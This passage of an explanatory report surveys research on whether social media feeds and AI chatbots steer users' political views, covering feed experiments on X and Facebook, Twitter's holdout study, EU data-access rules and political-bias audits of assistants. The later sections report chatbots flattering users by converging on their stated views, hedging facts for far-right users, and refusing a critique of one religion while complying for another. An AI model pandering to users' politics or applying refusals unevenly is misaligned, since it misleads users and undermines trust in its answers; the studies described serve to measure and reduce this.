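Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for a final survey, on average seven weeks and a day later. The researchers had no access to X's records, so they relied partly on participants' own reports of compliance. In the survey, 85.38 percent said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the actual setting, and among them the rate was 89.15 percent. People who agree to install a research tool may be more compliant than most, but the recorded rate was no lower than the self-reported one.

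Gauthier and colleagues compared people according to the feed that the generator had assigned them, even if they had ignored the assignment. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat estimate. Leaving out the people who didn't comply would have reintroduced self-selection, because they may differ from those who did. Keeping them in diluted the estimate somewhat, since a few people in each group were using the other feed. An estimate that corrects for this was very similar.

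About 21.8 percent of participants dropped out before the final survey. The rate was almost identical for the algorithmic and chronological feeds, but slightly higher for people who had to switch feeds (22.7 percent) than for those who didn't (20.9 percent). If, for example, liberals annoyed by the algorithm had quit, the remaining group would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds, which show how far an estimate could move if the surplus dropouts all came from one end of the scale. They concluded that dropouts don't explain the results.

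Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2 percent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and had a lower opinion of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

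Testing many survey questions will produce some differences by chance, so the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. The effects below are in standard deviations. For the four opinion measures, positive numbers mean more conservative views or, for Ukraine, more pro-Kremlin ones.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
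| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Investigations into Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Turning the algorithm on shifted the combined index by an estimated 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The 95 percent interval, from 0.04 to 0.21, excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 percent of it, or by 3 points on a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25. That is a modest change for one person, but it came from seven weeks of a default setting.

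None of the opinion measures changed significantly when the algorithm was switched off. That part of the study had three times as many people as the other, so its size doesn't explain the result. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index should have moved by about −0.12. It moved by +0.02, and the reported P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes −0.12.

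Partisanship and affective polarisation didn't change in either direction. The Meta study had also found no change in affective polarisation, but this doesn't rule out steering, because polarisation measures how far apart two camps are or how much they dislike each other, not which way people's beliefs move. A feed could make a whole population slightly more conservative without making anybody angrier at the other party or changing which party they support, and a study that measured only polarisation would miss the shift. If Gauthier and colleagues had left out the questions about policy and news, they would have reported a null result for X too.

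The average shift may also have come from Republicans and independents alone. Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X intended the effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says the effect could be a by-product of ranking posts for engagement when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative.

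### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

The researchers' explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that those choices outlast it.

The browser extension captured the first 100 posts that a participant would see under each setting, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person at the same moment. The algorithmic feed contained 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists. It raised the chance of seeing a conservative post by 2.9 percentage points and a liberal one by 1.0. (Since fewer posts were conservative to begin with, these are increases of about 20 and 3 percent.)

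The algorithm also affected which accounts people followed. Among participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, 11.7 percent of those who had switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was largest for conservative activists, and there was no significant change for liberal accounts. Once someone follows an activist, that activist's posts appear in the chronological feed as well. The researchers checked what the chronological setting would have shown each group by the end. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm, an increase of 60 percent.

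Most of the people who switched the algorithm off had used it for some time, and they kept following the accounts it had led them to. After the switch, their feed had no new suggestions from the algorithm but still showed posts from those accounts.

This explanation fits the data well, but few people followed a new kind of account, and fewer than 600 supplied their feeds at the end. Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again, which would have been the most direct test. Instead, the study switched it on for some people and off for others, and those who had chosen the chronological feed might already have been easier to influence. Reweighting each group to match the other's age, education and other recorded traits didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't remove differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

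Another, simpler possibility is that persuasion lasts. If a post convinced someone in May that the Trump investigations were unfair, he has no reason to change his mind in July because the post has stopped appearing. That would produce the same asymmetry even if nobody followed anyone new.

### What a removal experiment can miss

On either explanation, a null result from removing a system does not show that the system had no effect. Suppose Facebook's ranking introduced a woman to a partisan page in 2017, and she followed it and adopted some of its opinions. In September 2020, an experiment switches her to a chronological feed, where the page's posts keep appearing. In December, her answers match those of a similar woman in the control group, whose opinions had changed in the same way. The comparison shows no effect, although the ranking changed both women's opinions.

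A removal experiment estimates the added effect of a few more months of the algorithm on people who have already had years of it. This estimate helps in deciding whether to ban algorithmic feeds now, but it can't support a company's claim that its feed has never steered anyone. The same limit applies to the Meta experiments that removed reshares and like-minded sources.

Studies in which people leave a platform entirely, and so also lose the accounts they follow, are easier to reconcile with an effect of this kind. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and another in which leaving it before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, though the reduction fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

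None of this proves that Facebook steers its users. To show that, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people without it, which the Meta study didn't do. About half of the posts that Gauthier's participants saw on X were also political, compared with 13.5 percent on Facebook in the Meta study, so X had more material that could influence people. *Short term exposure filter bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization* describes four experiments on a website built to look like YouTube, in which just under 9,000 people chose from recommendations that the researchers had made more or less partisan. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. The researchers could not rule out effects from longer use, and like the Meta team they were looking for polarisation.

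The better experiment is harder to run because it needs people who haven't yet been exposed to the system, and a popular platform has few of them left. X had a sizeable minority who had opted out of the algorithmic feed, but even they had probably used it at some point, since it was the default. If so, the experiment may understate the algorithm's effect on a complete newcomer. A platform can solve this problem with a holdout group, a random share of users who never receive the feature, but outsiders can't create one.

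### Re-ranking a feed without the platform's consent

Gauthier's team could only choose between the two feeds that X offered. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found a way to alter the feed itself without asking X. (*Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.)

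Their participants installed a browser extension. Whenever someone opened X's "For you" page, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model then checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post that contained at least four of the eight counted as polarising. The server then sent the feed back in a new order, which added about three seconds to the usual loading time.

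The experiment took place during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged. For the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down some participants' feeds and inserted extra ones into other participants' feeds, near posts they would have seen anyway. Each treatment had its own control group, whose members used the same extension with an unaltered feed.

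Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party before and after the experiment, on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than the controls, with a 95 percent interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the two treatments pushed in opposite directions and had opposite effects, and short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern.

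People who know what an experiment is for may give the answers they think the researchers want. That probably wasn't a large problem here, because 74.2 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

Unlike this experiment, the other two found no change in affective polarisation. This may be because a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which cancel out. On Facebook it increased untrustworthy content and reduced incivility. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to the posts they thought most likely to breed hostility, and in the group that saw fewer of them, they removed about nine in ten from view. Their result also limits the lesson from X, because here a removal did have an effect. Feelings about the other party may depend on what a person has read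 recently, whereas an opinion about a criminal investigation, once formed, may persist without further exposure. A removal experiment can detect the first kind of influence but will tend to miss the second.

The extension can't test X's own choices, because the participants with unaltered feeds all had the same algorithm and the treated groups had a version that the researchers designed. The study therefore shows that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but Gauthier's study is better evidence on whether X's ranking changes what people think. The extension also worked only in desktop browsers, where few people may do most of their scrolling. It could reorder only what X had already sent, so the researchers had to use posts from other participants' feeds to add extra polarising ones. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study didn't measure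 how long the change lasted.

Still, a company can't veto a study like this, and it can't easily tell which users are in it, so it would be hard for the company to interfere. But X could have changed its algorithm for unrelated reasons halfway through either experiment, and the researchers might never have known. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such a change was possible during theirs.

### Effects that reach both groups

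Random assignment also relies on the assumption that treating one person does not affect anyone else. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that this assumption often fails on social media, and that randomised trials are therefore poorly suited to questions about whole societies, such as whether platforms have polarised a country.

Suppose X's algorithm rewards angry posts, and politicians respond by getting angrier. Their speeches reach people on the algorithmic feed, people on the chronological feed and people who have never opened X. An experiment that compares the opinions of the two feed groups can't detect any effect the speeches had on both, because that shared effect cancels out. The neutral puppet accounts that some auditors use wouldn't help, because they have no beliefs to compare. Recruiting more participants would narrow the confidence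 interval around the difference between the groups, but it wouldn't reveal the shared effect.

Researchers can measure some of the influence that spreads between people by assigning whole towns or circles of friends to the same feed, so that people mostly hear from others in their own group. This requires control over far more accounts than a survey company can recruit, and it would still miss influence that spreads through national politicians, because they speak to every group.

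## Testing feeds with the platform's own records

The company that runs a feed can experiment on far more people than a survey firm can recruit. Platforms constantly test changes on random groups of users (A/B tests), and they also log what everyone else sees. Researchers in Europe can now apply for some of these records. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and lists examples of what they might request, including each user's history of content seen and clicked, the data behind personalised recommendations, A/B test results, and changelogs (dated lists of changes) for content moderation systems.

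A platform's own records are useful because they contain in full what outside tests only sample. TikTok's logs cover every real user and include the measures of engagement that Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't see. Readers of the Facebook experiment would have learned about Meta's emergency measures from a complete changelog. Records can also be used to study the past, since a company may still have the logs of what its feed showed people before the last election.

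### Twitter's holdout group

Twitter (now X) published a study of its own records in 2021. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues) tested whether the ranked feed gave some political parties a larger audience than others.

They could do this because when Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of its users worldwide on a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The study compared this holdout group with a random 4 percent of the other users, who had the ranked feed unless they had switched it off. According to The Conversation's *Twitter’s algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*, the two groups contained 11.6 million and 46.5 million people.

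For each party, the researchers counted how many users in each group saw at least one of its politicians' tweets in a given period, such as a day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. They then calculated

Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party reaches 6 percent of people with ranked feeds and 3 percent of people with chronological ones, its amplification is 6/3 − 1, or 100 percent. An amplification of zero means the ranking makes no difference to the party's reach.

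The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. In each country they compared the largest mainstream parties of the left and right. The party of the right gained significantly more from ranking in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, but the difference in Germany was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom it was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. Removing senior members of the government from the data made little difference.

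All the major parties had positive scores, but the gap between their scores is better evidence of slant. The ranked feed could increase almost anyone's reach, because it includes tweets from accounts that a user doesn't follow and may also keep people on the site for longer.

Parties at the extremes generally gained less than moderate ones in the same country, contrary to a common fear about such algorithms. The study also found no consistent advantage for parties in government or in opposition.

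But when the researchers looked at politicians one at a time, they found no significant link between a politician's party and their amplification. Both results can be right because politicians share audiences, and a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles the reach of all four from 10 users to 20. The first party's politicians reach the same 10 people in chronological feeds but two separate groups of 20 in ranked feeds, so the party's reach grows from 10 to 40. The second party's politicians have separate audiences in both feeds, so its reach grows from 20 to 40. The first party's amplification is 300 percent and the second's is 100 percent, although every politician gained equally.

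A company could therefore use the same logs to report either that ranking favours the right or that it found no partisan difference. The party figure seems more relevant to steering, since a voter who sees any of a party's politicians has heard from the party. But it counts people, not views, so somebody who saw one Conservative tweet that day counts as much as somebody who saw fifty.

Huszár and colleagues also studied about 100 million tweets that linked to news articles. Even with complete records, the result depended on whose ratings they used to classify the news outlets as left or right. With ratings from AllSides, an American company that scores media bias, ranking favoured partisan sources over centrist ones and the partisan right slightly over the partisan left. With ratings from a second company, Ad Fontes, the partisan left came out well behind, at 10.5 percent, and most of the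 other differences were small. The two companies agree fairly well about right-wing outlets and less well about left-wing ones.

The researchers did not explain why the right gained more, though they suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. The study is evidence that the output was slanted compared with a chronological feed, but it doesn't show what anyone at Twitter intended.

The holdout group wasn't fully isolated from the ranking either. Its members saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had chosen to share, which probably made the groups more alike and the measured effects too small. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

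The largest gap is that nobody asked these users what they believed. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had to rely on people who had probably used the algorithmic feed before, whereas Twitter had millions of users it had never given a ranked feed. Surveying even a few thousand of them, and as many users who had the ranked feed, could have tested for years of accumulated influence on opinion. Only Twitter could have run that survey. Five of the Twitter study's six authors worked there and the sixth was a paid consultant. They published a result that was awkward for the company, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison for later years.

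### Closed research tools and published code

Companies used to give outsiders some data voluntarily. Twitter, now called X, let academics collect tweets through a free research API, an interface that lets programs request data. Meta offered CrowdTangle, a tool for following how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. Goanta and Iamnitchi write in *If at first you don’t succeed* that X now charges high fees and that TikTok's research API is incomplete and buggy. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) say in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that platforms are restricting access partly to stop rival AI developers from training on their data.

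These closures hurt research on what people post more than research on steering. CrowdTangle counted likes, comments and shares, but it couldn't show which users had seen a post, so it was never a substitute for exposure records.

In the same year that it withdrew the free API, Twitter published much of the source code behind its recommendations. For each post, a model predicted how likely the user was to respond in various ways, and the system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. Notes released with the code listed the weights at that time, and a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (13.5 versus 0.5). On these two measures, a post with a 10 percent chance of a like and no chance of a reply would score 0.05, while a post with a 2 percent chance of each would score 0.28 and rank well above it.

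Readers also found labels in the code that marked authors as Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to compile statistics, and the company soon deleted them. Published code is useful for this kind of check because an explicit instruction to promote one party would be hard to hide in it.

But code is poor evidence of what a feed shows people. Twitter held back the trained models and the user data they were trained on, which determine which posts are predicted to get replies. If conservative activists drew more replies, the formula would promote their posts even if nothing in it referred to politics. When Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment a few months after the release, they still had to pay thousands of people to find out how the algorithm affected opinions. Outsiders also can't confirm that the company runs the published version,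 or that it will still be running it next month.

In January 2026, X published code for a newer system that leaves most of the ranking to a model based on Grok and has far fewer hand-written rules, so people can learn less from reading the code. As a feed relies more on what a model has learnt, testing it depends more on records of what the model did.

### What Article 40 lets researchers request

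The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this cooperation a legal duty. The duty applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT was recently included as a search engine. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain the conditions for each.

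| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public: what people can already see on the platform | Non-public, such as exposure histories and A/B test results |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Independent researchers affiliated with a research organisation, who must become "vetted researchers" |
| Who decides | The platform, subject to enforcement by the Commission | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
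| Purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, or assessing what a platform does about those risks |

Both routes require researchers to disclose their funding and protect the data. Vetted researchers must also publish their results free of charge.

The Act's systemic risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, so a study of steering could qualify. A team might request records of what a random sample of German users saw on X in the six weeks before an election, along with any comparison X had made with users on chronological feeds. The team probably couldn't ask whether X had changed opinion in the United States, because the research must concern risks in the EU.

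### A request for TikTok data

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a third researcher, from two Dutch universities, applied under paragraph 4 on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's online portal opened. The rules took effect the next day. They wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden payments to influencers and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost on TikTok. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API didn't reliably supply, and for non-public data such as reports by users, reshares outside the platform and internal guidelines on enforcing TikTok's rules.

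Every EU country has a regulator for the Act, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The team applied to the Dutch one, which could give only a non-binding opinion. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, had to decide. It handles most of the large platforms for the same reason. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide and can extend this if it gives reasons. It rejected the application on 19 February 2026.

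The request had failed five of seven criteria. The team hadn't proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, partly because they had sent documents in the wrong language. They also hadn't given enough evidence of commercial independence or data security, justified the data and time periods they wanted, or explained how they would publish results without exposing personal data. None of these faults concerned the value of the research question. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had written something like a grant application, when the procedure called for a legal filing prepared with help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They had also applied before the Irish coordinator published its guidance.

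A refused applicant in Ireland has 14 days to ask for a review under the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission's updated text, 2009).

If the Irish coordinator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the deadline and the form of access. It would also have published a summary on the portal. Irish law then obliges the platform to provide the data, but the platform can first ask the coordinator to amend the request, on either of two grounds:

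- it doesn't have access to the data, for example because they don't exist or are encrypted; or
- sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets.

A platform that loses this argument has five working days to propose mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline. If it agrees, the parties have 20 working days to begin and at most 40 more to finish, and if they reach no deal, the coordinator's decision stands. With the original 80, these periods total 145 working days, or about seven months, not counting the time needed to rule on the amendment. A platform can also go to court. A briefing by the Irish law firm Matheson, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, says a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may need to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives.

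### The first year of applications

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications under paragraph 4, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and their subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. At about the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

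On 16 September, the media researcher Axel Bruns took notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to his notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), coordinators had still not approved any paragraph 4 applications. He mentions a few successful applications under Article 40 as a whole, but these were presumably for public data. So almost eleven months after the rules took effect, the paragraph 4 procedure had produced no evidence about whether any feed was steering its users.

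AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, was one of the applicants still without data. In the first week of the new rules it asked for records about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary. A puppet audit could not have answered that question. The group had also noticed that summaries on political subjects became rarer after it complained to the German coordinator, but it couldn't tell whether the complaint was the reason. It had filed an earlier request, about chatbots and the European elections, in February 2024, when paragraph 4 was originally due to take effect, but the detailed rules took another 20 months.

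Public data have been easier to get, though approval rates differ greatly between platforms. X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to another post on Snurblog, Bruns's site. Approved researchers can still get incomplete data, and gaps in TikTok's API were one reason the Dutch team turned to paragraph 4.

The Commission has been more forceful in enforcing the duty to share public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were in breach. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that on 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million, its first non-compliance decision under the Act. Only part of the case concerned research. The Commission also objected to the blue check mark that X sells, because buyers could appear verified without a meaningful identity check.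 But it cites the fine as an example of enforcing access to public data, and says it will monitor vetted researchers' access in the same way.

### Privacy, trade secrets and missing comparisons

Platforms have argued that their data are too sensitive to share and that researchers would handle them carelessly. The privacy concern is reasonable, because a list of everything a person has watched can reveal their health, religion or politics, and the people in a random sample haven't agreed to take part. Bruns's notes record the retort that the same platforms sell such data to paying customers. A better answer is that the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without taking a copy away. Even after their rejection, Goanta and Iamnitchi defended strict safeguards for data this sensitive, though they saw a drawback for science, since other researchers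 may be unable to check findings based on data that nobody can share.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse. Under the European Commission's regulation, commercial considerations should affect how a platform provides data but should not automatically excuse it from doing so. A study of slant may not need the most valuable secrets, because researchers can measure what users saw without learning how the ranking model works. Huszár and colleagues, for example, did not need to analyse the model to compare the parties' reach.

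The form in which companies supply their data is a harder problem. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the Act never defines "data" and that platforms exploit this by offering predefined datasets that are aggregated and anonymised. A table of average slant by country, for example, could hide opposite shifts among left-wing and right-wing users. Google tells vetted researchers to use its data room and accept its terms of service. Pierri and colleagues describe platforms that would prefer to keep the data and test researchers' hypotheses themselves, which would leave the platforms in control of the analysis.

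Under the rules, the coordinator decides the form of access, whatever the company suggests. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data that the catalogues omit. Platforms are also supposed to supply documentation and let researchers use their own analytical tools. But Bruns describes the catalogues as highly superficial, and researchers can't easily request a record they don't know exists.

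A researcher also has to trust that the records are complete. An auditor could record everything a puppet account receives and compare it with the company's log for that account. Users could provide a similar check by downloading their own data and donating it to researchers. Boutopoulou, writing about a British task force on data access, recommends combining public data, data donated by users and company records.

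Even perfect logs provide no baseline unless the platform randomly assigned some users to a comparison group, as Twitter did with its holdout group. Without one, researchers have the same problem as if they had surveyed people who chose different feeds, because the groups may have differed from the start.

A/B tests may fill part of this gap, since they assign users at random and researchers can request the results. But companies usually run them to find out whether a change increases clicks or time on the site, and a short test may not measure political content, let alone belief. Article 40 entitles researchers to data that a platform holds but doesn't let them order an experiment, and a platform can object to a request on the ground that the data don't exist. If a company has never kept a holdout group, researchers could receive all its data and still be unable to estimate how its feed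 affected users' opinions.

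## Can simulated users test a conversational assistant?

Anyone can ask ChatGPT, Claude or Grok a question and save the answer, so outsiders can test an assistant without a regulator's approval or the company's logs. Many published tests of political bias in assistants are sock-puppet audits, even if they aren't called that, and most of the procedure that Haroon's team used on YouTube also works on assistants.

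| Part of a feed audit | Equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Viewing history | A stated or implied identity, the earlier turns of the conversation, and whatever the product has stored about the user |
| Recommended videos or posts | The text of the reply, including any sources it recommends |
| One list of recommendations | Many replies to the same question |
| A slant score for each item, based on who shares it | A grade for each reply, usually from another language model |

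The easiest way to give a simulated user political views is to put a sentence such as "I'm a conservative Republican" before the question. A slower way is to reveal the views gradually over a conversation. A third is to use the memory that some products keep of their users. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used two political personas and a neutral one to study how ChatGPT's answers change with its memory and with custom instructions, which are standing requests that a user writes once for all their chats. Penn State describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and the researchers concluded that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them. Few simulated users are run for long enough to build up a comparable memory.

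Replies also vary from one try to the next, so a single answer is weak evidence. Suppose an assistant adds a warning to 30 percent of its replies to conservatives. An auditor who asks once learns little about that rate, but an estimate from 100 tries will usually fall within 9 percentage points of it. The auditor needs that many tries for every question and every persona, but generating the replies costs little.

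Assistant replies are harder to score than items in a feed, because each reply is newly written, has no sharing history and needs its own grade. Auditors with tens of thousands of replies usually have another language model grade them. They often use a model to write or play the personas too, so a test of one model can depend on two others.

### Simulated users who argue

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek play users who talked to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, an older model) and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Each simulated user had one of five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times.

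The simulated users were instructed to try to win the assistant over. They argued from their ideology without ever naming it, in messages the length of a social media post. They ended the chat with one codeword if they thought they had succeeded and another if they thought they never would.

*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the assistants converged on the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to users with different politics, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

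The user's politics affected the answers to some factual questions more than others. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in roughly 60 to 70 percent of its replies to the far-right user and in over 85 percent of its replies to centrists and liberals. The far-right user more often got a softer answer that acknowledged "concerns" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. But when the researchers asked what causes global warming, or whether vaccines do more harm than good, the user's politics made almost no difference. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the assistants adapt their answers to the user when a question leaves room to hedge.

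The 60 to 90 percent figure should be interpreted cautiously, because one measure of agreement was a codeword that the simulated user gave to declare it. Sympathetic users declared agreement in 68 to 98 percent of conversations, depending on their politics, and confrontational ones in 50 to 89 percent. That difference may reflect the simulated users' temperament as much as anything the assistant wrote. Some of the positions were also easy to accept. The far-right user believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and an assistant can agree with that without endorsing anything false about vaccines.

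The researchers also tested the simulated users. When asked to identify the speaker from an opening message, GPT-4o could usually tell liberals from conservatives but often confused the two conservative characters. The simulated users kept their assigned positions in more than 85 percent of conversations under most conditions, so the agreement didn't come mainly from them changing their positions. Bisbee and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because real people express their politics less clearly and less consistently. They found a weaker version of the pattern in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Consistent with this, the Princeton audit of real ChatGPT accounts found a shift of only 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

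### Why average slant misses flattery

Pooling all users can hide this behaviour, as it could have in the Princeton audit. In a simplified model,

slant of the reply = a + b × p

where p is the user's politics, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), *a* is the slant that everybody gets, and *b* is how far the assistant adapts to the user. If there are as many users on the left as on the right, the average slant is just *a*. An assistant with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5 gives conservatives replies at +0.5 and liberals replies at −0.5, and it scores a perfect zero on average.

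Both *a* and *b* can differ between products. Bisbee and colleagues found that Grok recommended conservative outlets such as Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did, which suggests a higher *a* for news sources. But both assistants adapted their recommendations to the user, so *b* was above zero for each.

The model also shows how a chatbot could flatter its users and still moderate their views. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, summarises a Financial Times analysis in which every major chatbot nudged users towards more moderate views, with Grok pulling towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. With *b* = 0.5, a firm conservative at +1 gets a reply at +0.5, which is more conservative than the reply a liberal gets but less conservative than his own view. Flattery and moderation would then be compatible findings, like those of the YouTube audits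 that seemed to disagree.

To estimate *a* directly, an auditor needs a user with no politics. On a feed, a new account that follows nobody comes close. For assistants, most audits have used a question with no persona attached, but Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that such a question isn't neutral.

They gave six models three sets of survey questions on politics and varied only what the asker said about himself. Two of the sets came from Pew, an American polling organisation. For the larger Pew set, the researchers could check whether each model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. The results for the 500 most partisan questions in that set were:

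| What the asker said | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| He was a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| He was a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The researchers then asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no persona, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, close to the 87 percent for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the person, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies, and often mentioned the multiple-choice format as a clue.

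If that is right, *p* is well below zero for a blank question. An assistant with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5 that treats the asker as a left-leaning academic (*p* = −0.8, say) will score −0.4. The auditor will then report a left-wing bias, even though the assistant leans left only when it takes the asker to be left-wing.

The data can be read in other ways. A model might really lean left and have little room to move further in that direction. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models with the strongest initial lean also moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker. But if the conservative sentence moves every model to about the same position, the ones that started further left would move further anyway. The models may also have mistaken the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" for an invitation to answer in character. And, as the researchers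 acknowledge, a model's account of what the asker wants may not describe what produced its answer.

A practical response is to use two opposite simulated users instead of looking for a neutral one. In the simplified model, the average of their scores gives *a* and half the difference gives *b*. Applied roughly to the table, this puts the models closer to Democrats on between 50 and 68 percent of the questions. At least part of the lean therefore probably remains, but it is smaller than it appeared from the blank questions.

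### The same request from opposing sides

A matched-prompt test leaves out the persona and varies the request instead. The auditor asks for the same thing about each side of a dispute, such as an argument for gun control and an argument for Second Amendment rights, and compares the two replies. This can reveal uneven treatment that neither reply shows alone. For example, GPT-5.5 refused to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique. That reply looks reasonable on its own, but GPT-5.5 answered the same request about Christianity with a list of ten charges.

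That example comes from Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Their benchmark has 50 pairs of topics, including immigration reform and border security, Obama and Reagan, and The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. They asked for both praise and criticism of each topic in five different wordings, which came to 1,000 paired queries per model. A judge model then gave two kinds of grade:

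- *Sentiment consistency.* The judge reads both replies together and looks for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side. It marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- *Helpfulness consistency.* The judge reads each reply separately and marks it as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful.

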